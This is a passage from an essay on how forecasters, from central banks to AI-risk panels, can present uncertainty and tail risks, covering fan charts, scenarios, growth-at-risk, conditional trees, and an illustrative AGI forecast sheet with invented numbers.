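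Central banks usually base the width of a fan chart's bands on their past forecast errors, so a shock like Covid-19 makes later fans much wider even if nothing similar is about to happen. Fan charts also work badly when outcomes fall into separate groups, as they did in 2020, before anyone knew whether a vaccine would arrive in time.

In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, published an independent review of the Bank of England's forecasting. He said fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and that the public paid them little attention, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. He wanted the Bank to drop the charts and regularly publish alternative scenarios. The Bank accepted all 12 of his recommendations.

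By early 2026 the Bank of England was publishing scenarios next to a central projection. Its February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) called the projection a reasonable baseline if neither of two risks, persistent inflation and weak demand, materialized to a meaningful degree. The condition is clear, but readers would also want to know how likely it was to hold. In April, when war in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, said this had happened only once before in recent memory, in May 2020.

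In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) also defended the fan chart. He accepted that the Bank had mixed statistics on past errors with ad hoc judgments, and that it had lacked a separate tool for discussing tail events. But he argued that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone draws it, and that a forecast without a fan can look more precise than it is.

Recent experiments give him some support. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed inflation forecasts in several formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. About half of the public participants could correctly read the chance of a given outcome from a fan chart, more than with any other format. When the forecast was a single line, which gives no information about uncertainty, half of the public participants thought it showed little uncertainty.

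In a second experiment, with about 1,600 observations, people made their own inflation forecasts, saw a central bank's forecast as either a line or a fan, and then learned that the bank had been wrong. At first, the line brought people's forecasts 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's than the fan did. But when inflation came in far above the bank's forecast and moved away from its longer-range forecast, people who had seen the fan stayed about 0.25 points closer to that longer-range forecast than people who had seen the line. Once the bank issued a new forecast, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

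McMahon and colleagues also asked participants for a range that would almost certainly contain the true figure. Most gave a range narrower than the one that had contained the middle half of past inflation figures. Fan charts covering 90 percent of outcomes widened people's ranges by about a tenth of the width of that historical range, while charts covering 70 percent made little difference. Readers may therefore need to see most of the distribution before they allow for its tails.

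These participants earned money for accurate answers, so the results don't refute Bernanke's point that few people look at fan charts in ordinary life. The fan charts also came from the same model that generated the inflation figures, so their probabilities were correct. AI forecasters have no such model. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe could also lie entirely outside a 90 percent band.

### Growth-at-risk and risk registers

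A forecaster can instead publish one bad outcome next to the central one. In *Vulnerable Growth* (2019), Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone estimated how the distribution of future US economic growth changes with financial conditions, such as the cost of borrowing. They used quantile regression, which fits a line that a chosen share of outcomes should fall below. For the 5th percentile, the method penalizes an outcome below the line 19 times as heavily as one the same distance above it, so about 5 percent of outcomes fall below the fitted line.

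When financial conditions worsened, the low percentiles of growth fell sharply while the high ones hardly moved. Publishing only a central forecast would have hidden much of that change. The IMF has since published low percentiles of this kind, known as growth-at-risk.

A percentile shows where the tail begins but not how far it extends. Suppose growth follows a bell curve centered on 2 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, which puts the 5th percentile at −1.3 percent. Adding a 2 percent chance that output falls by a tenth lowers the percentile to about −1.7 percent, and adding a 2 percent chance of losing all output instead lowers it to exactly the same figure. But the expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes, is about −5.5 percent in the first case and −42 percent in the second. Adrian and colleagues calculated this measure too, and anyone who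 adapts growth-at-risk to AI should publish it. Calculating it for AI would still require a probability of catastrophe from somewhere other than past growth data.

Governments use risk registers to report possible disasters that may not show up in growth data. The UK's National Risk Register places each risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. In the 2023 edition, the likelihood bands run from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst case" instead of a typical one. A pandemic is at the highest impact level, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent.

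The register shows that an official body can publish such numbers. But ministers can defend their pandemic estimate by pointing to past pandemics, and would find it harder to defend an estimate for AI. The 2023 edition left AI off the grid, along with other long-term "chronic" risks.

A register for AI would also need more levels of impact. The current highest level starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so an industrial accident that killed 2,000 people would have the same impact level as human extinction.

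### Scenarios with and without probabilities

Unlike a position on a grid, a scenario can describe how a disaster would unfold. In the BIS survey, the share of central banks that published scenarios rose from about a quarter before Covid-19 to about 45 percent in 2025. These banks rarely present more than one or two scenarios at a time, so choosing one risk can draw attention away from others that are just as serious. It is also hard to choose how severe a scenario should be, because a mild one adds little to the baseline and readers may dismiss a severe one as too unlikely to matter.

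If a forecaster gives no probabilities, readers will supply their own. Taylor cites a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member of the same committee, that people tend to treat the middle one of an odd number of scenarios as central. In April 2026, the Bank's middle scenario, B, assumed a more persistent energy shock than market prices implied. According to Taylor, a forecast made in the traditional way would have fallen between B and the milder scenario A. The severe scenario, C, assumed energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by options markets. Anyone who gave the three scenarios equal weight would have greatly overestimated the chance of prices that high.

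Readers may also mistake a scenario for a prediction. *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* lists explaining the difference to the public as a key challenge for epidemiologists, who used scenarios heavily during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Taylor suggests publishing some guidance on probabilities with the scenarios. If the scenarios cover every possibility and don't overlap, assigning each one a probability produces an unconditional forecast. Forecasters who reasonably doubt that they can put a single number on the probability of a catastrophe can give a range for that scenario and single figures for the others.

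### Conditional trees

A forecast for 2100 gives readers almost nothing to check for decades. A conditional tree links it to events that could happen sooner. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5 percent and the chance of some warning event by 2030 at 10 percent. She will raise her risk estimate to 23 percent if the event happens and lower it to 3 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two branches have to average out to her original figure, and here they do, since 0.10 × 23 + 0.90 × 3 = 5. If they didn't, at least one of her numbers would be wrong.

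In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for good warning events by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on extinction from AI. They wrote 75 questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of the risk. A question counted as more informative the more its answer was expected to change that estimate. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

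One of the best questions was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives in some country by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. A government could watch for that without agreeing on the risk in 2100. But even the most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, reached only about 6 percent of the maximum possible score. The trees leave most of the disagreement about 2100 unresolved, and this result comes from only eight forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that the method takes a lot of work.

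### What readers take from words and numbers

Official bodies often describe a tail in words, such as "unlikely" or "risks are on the downside", but words can make a remote danger sound more likely than the forecaster meant. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how more than 200 people understood sentences from the climate panel's reports. The panel defines its terms numerically, with "very unlikely" meaning a chance below 10 percent. Readers' estimates were closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the words helped. Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern in samples from 24 countries.

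Vague wording can also reduce trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, had 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The vague statement lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by 0.17, which was not statistically significant. The range also had almost no effect on trust in the people who wrote the report. A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, advises against replacing a range with a general statement of uncertainty.

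*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which 8 to 20 percent of participants took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, while 25 to 49 percent took it as a sign of honesty and competence. An official body that publishes a range will probably gain more trust than it loses, but critics will be able to quote the range against it.

These studies are weaker evidence about whether reporting the tail alarms people. In the experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, stating the uncertainty had no significant effect on people's mood, but a probability of human extinction is more likely to frighten people than a range for the number of tigers in India. But leaving out the number doesn't prevent alarm, as the 1976 swine flu program showed.

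Layout also affects how people read a risk. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reports three experiments in which nearly 1,200 people read about a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. In the basic version, people who also saw the 58 percent divided among several kinds of flea judged infection less likely, by 0.70 standard deviations. Much of the difference came from a minority who gave very low answers, some of whom had averaged the percentages instead of adding them. A pie chart reduced the effect to 0.23 standard deviations, and giving people a similar addition problem first eliminated it, but these remedies helped less in other scenarios. When people make their own estimates, support theory predicts the opposite effect, that dividing a risk into parts makes it seem more likely. A forecaster who lists several routes to catastrophe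 should therefore print the total prominently.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether readers remember the condition a forecast depends on. McMahon and colleagues left scenarios out of their study. Researchers could test this cheaply by putting the condition in the title for some readers and in the text for others, then asking them a week later what the forecast had assumed.

The best evidence for now comes from Australia. In February 2021, the Reserve Bank of Australia said that it would not raise interest rates until inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3 percent, and that it did not expect this before 2024. It raised rates in May 2022. The bank's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* found that many people had taken 2024 as a promise, because a date is easier to recall than a set of conditions. The guidance had helped lower borrowing costs early in the pandemic,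 but raising rates sooner than people thought it had promised badly damaged the bank's reputation. Its board had considered describing the uncertainty more fully and decided against it, partly for fear of making the message less clear.

### A forecast sheet

An AI forecaster could combine several of these formats on one page. All the numbers in this example are invented. Imagine that a panel of ten forecasters has estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2035:

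| What happens by the end of 2035 | Chance | Chance of AGI in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major disruption | 85% | 60% | 51.0 points |
| A war that cuts off the supply of chips | 8% | 20% | 1.6 points |
| A deliberate halt | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points |
| A catastrophe before AGI | 2% | 0% | 0 points |
| **All outcomes** | **100%** | | **about 53%** |

| Catastrophe and method | Panel's answer |
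|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe within ten years of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2035 | 10% |
| Range the panel considers reasonable for that chance | 3–25% |
| **Chance of a catastrophe before AGI or within ten years of it** | **about 7% (range 4–15%)** |
| Pooling method | Arithmetic mean; the median for catastrophe after AGI is 4% |

A baseline forecast would give only the 60 percent from the top row. The unconditional figure is 53 percent, and the 7-point difference would change few people's plans. The second table matters more, because the probability of AGI, conditional or not, doesn't show how dangerous AGI would be. The 7 percent risk is the 2 percent risk of an earlier catastrophe plus 10 percent of the 53 percent. It leaves out the danger from AGI that arrives after 2035, and the sheet should say so.

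Readers who disagree with the panel can change one row and keep the rest. Someone who puts the chance of war at 25 percent and the chance of no disruption at 68 percent would get a total of about 46 percent. If war broke out, readers could see that the panel's forecast had fallen to 20 percent without guessing what it had assumed, much as readers of the IMF's reference forecast could turn to another row. In 2036, anyone could check which row came true and whether AGI arrived.

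The rows must not overlap, so the panel needs a rule for a war that leads governments to halt AI development, such as counting only whichever came first. The panel also has to say how long a halt must last to count, so that it is clear whether a delay like Anthropic's qualifies.

The listed disruptions would all delay AGI. A sudden jump in capability would bring it sooner, but the 60 percent already includes that possibility without showing it separately. The panel could split the first row into a 10 percent chance of a jump, with AGI 95 percent likely, and a 75 percent chance of steady progress, with AGI about 55 percent likely. The total would hardly change, but a safety team would learn that the panel took a jump seriously.

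Pooling forecasts can introduce an error if the panel averages each column separately. Suppose one forecaster gives a 95 percent chance of no disruption and an 80 percent chance of AGI in that case, which contributes 76 points to the overall chance of AGI. Another gives 75 and 40 percent, which contributes 30. The average contribution is 53 points, but the column averages are 85 and 60 percent, which multiply to 51. The panel should average the contributions, then divide by the average chance of each row to get the chance of AGI in that row. Using medians can cause another problem, because the median chances of the rows may not add up to 100 percent.

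Critics could reasonably say that a figure like 53 percent is falsely precise. Rounding helps, and so does checking whether the decision depends on the disputed number. A precaution worth taking at a 1 percent risk of catastrophe is worth taking anywhere in the panel's 4 to 15 percent range. But if a precaution is worth taking only above 10 percent, the sheet shows that the evidence doesn't settle whether to take it. Readers would miss this if the sheet gave a single number without a range or left the risk out.

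Many people will read only the title, and a condition can disappear there, as the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast shows. The title should therefore give the unconditional probability, such as "About a 53 percent chance of AGI by 2035". If there is room for a second number, it should be the 7 percent.

An official body may not want to publish that second number itself. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, needs a single path for estimating the cost of bills, and publishing a disputed extinction risk could make it a political target. It could keep its baseline, state that the baseline assumes no AI catastrophe, and refer readers to an outside panel's estimates. This would protect the agency from some criticism, although a politician who disliked the panel could still attack the agency for citing it.

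### When a conditional forecast is enough

Most forecasts don't need a full sheet of tail scenarios beside the baseline. A company ordering computer chips for the next three months can assume no war will start, because the chance is small in that time and the company could cancel or resell some of the chips. A budget office can likewise keep its single baseline for a highway bill.

A conditional forecast is also right for someone who controls the condition, such as a government deciding whether to halt AI development. But that government would need the chance of catastrophe with and without a halt too, because the date AGI would arrive if development continued at full speed shows how long the government has to act but not how dangerous it would be to do nothing.
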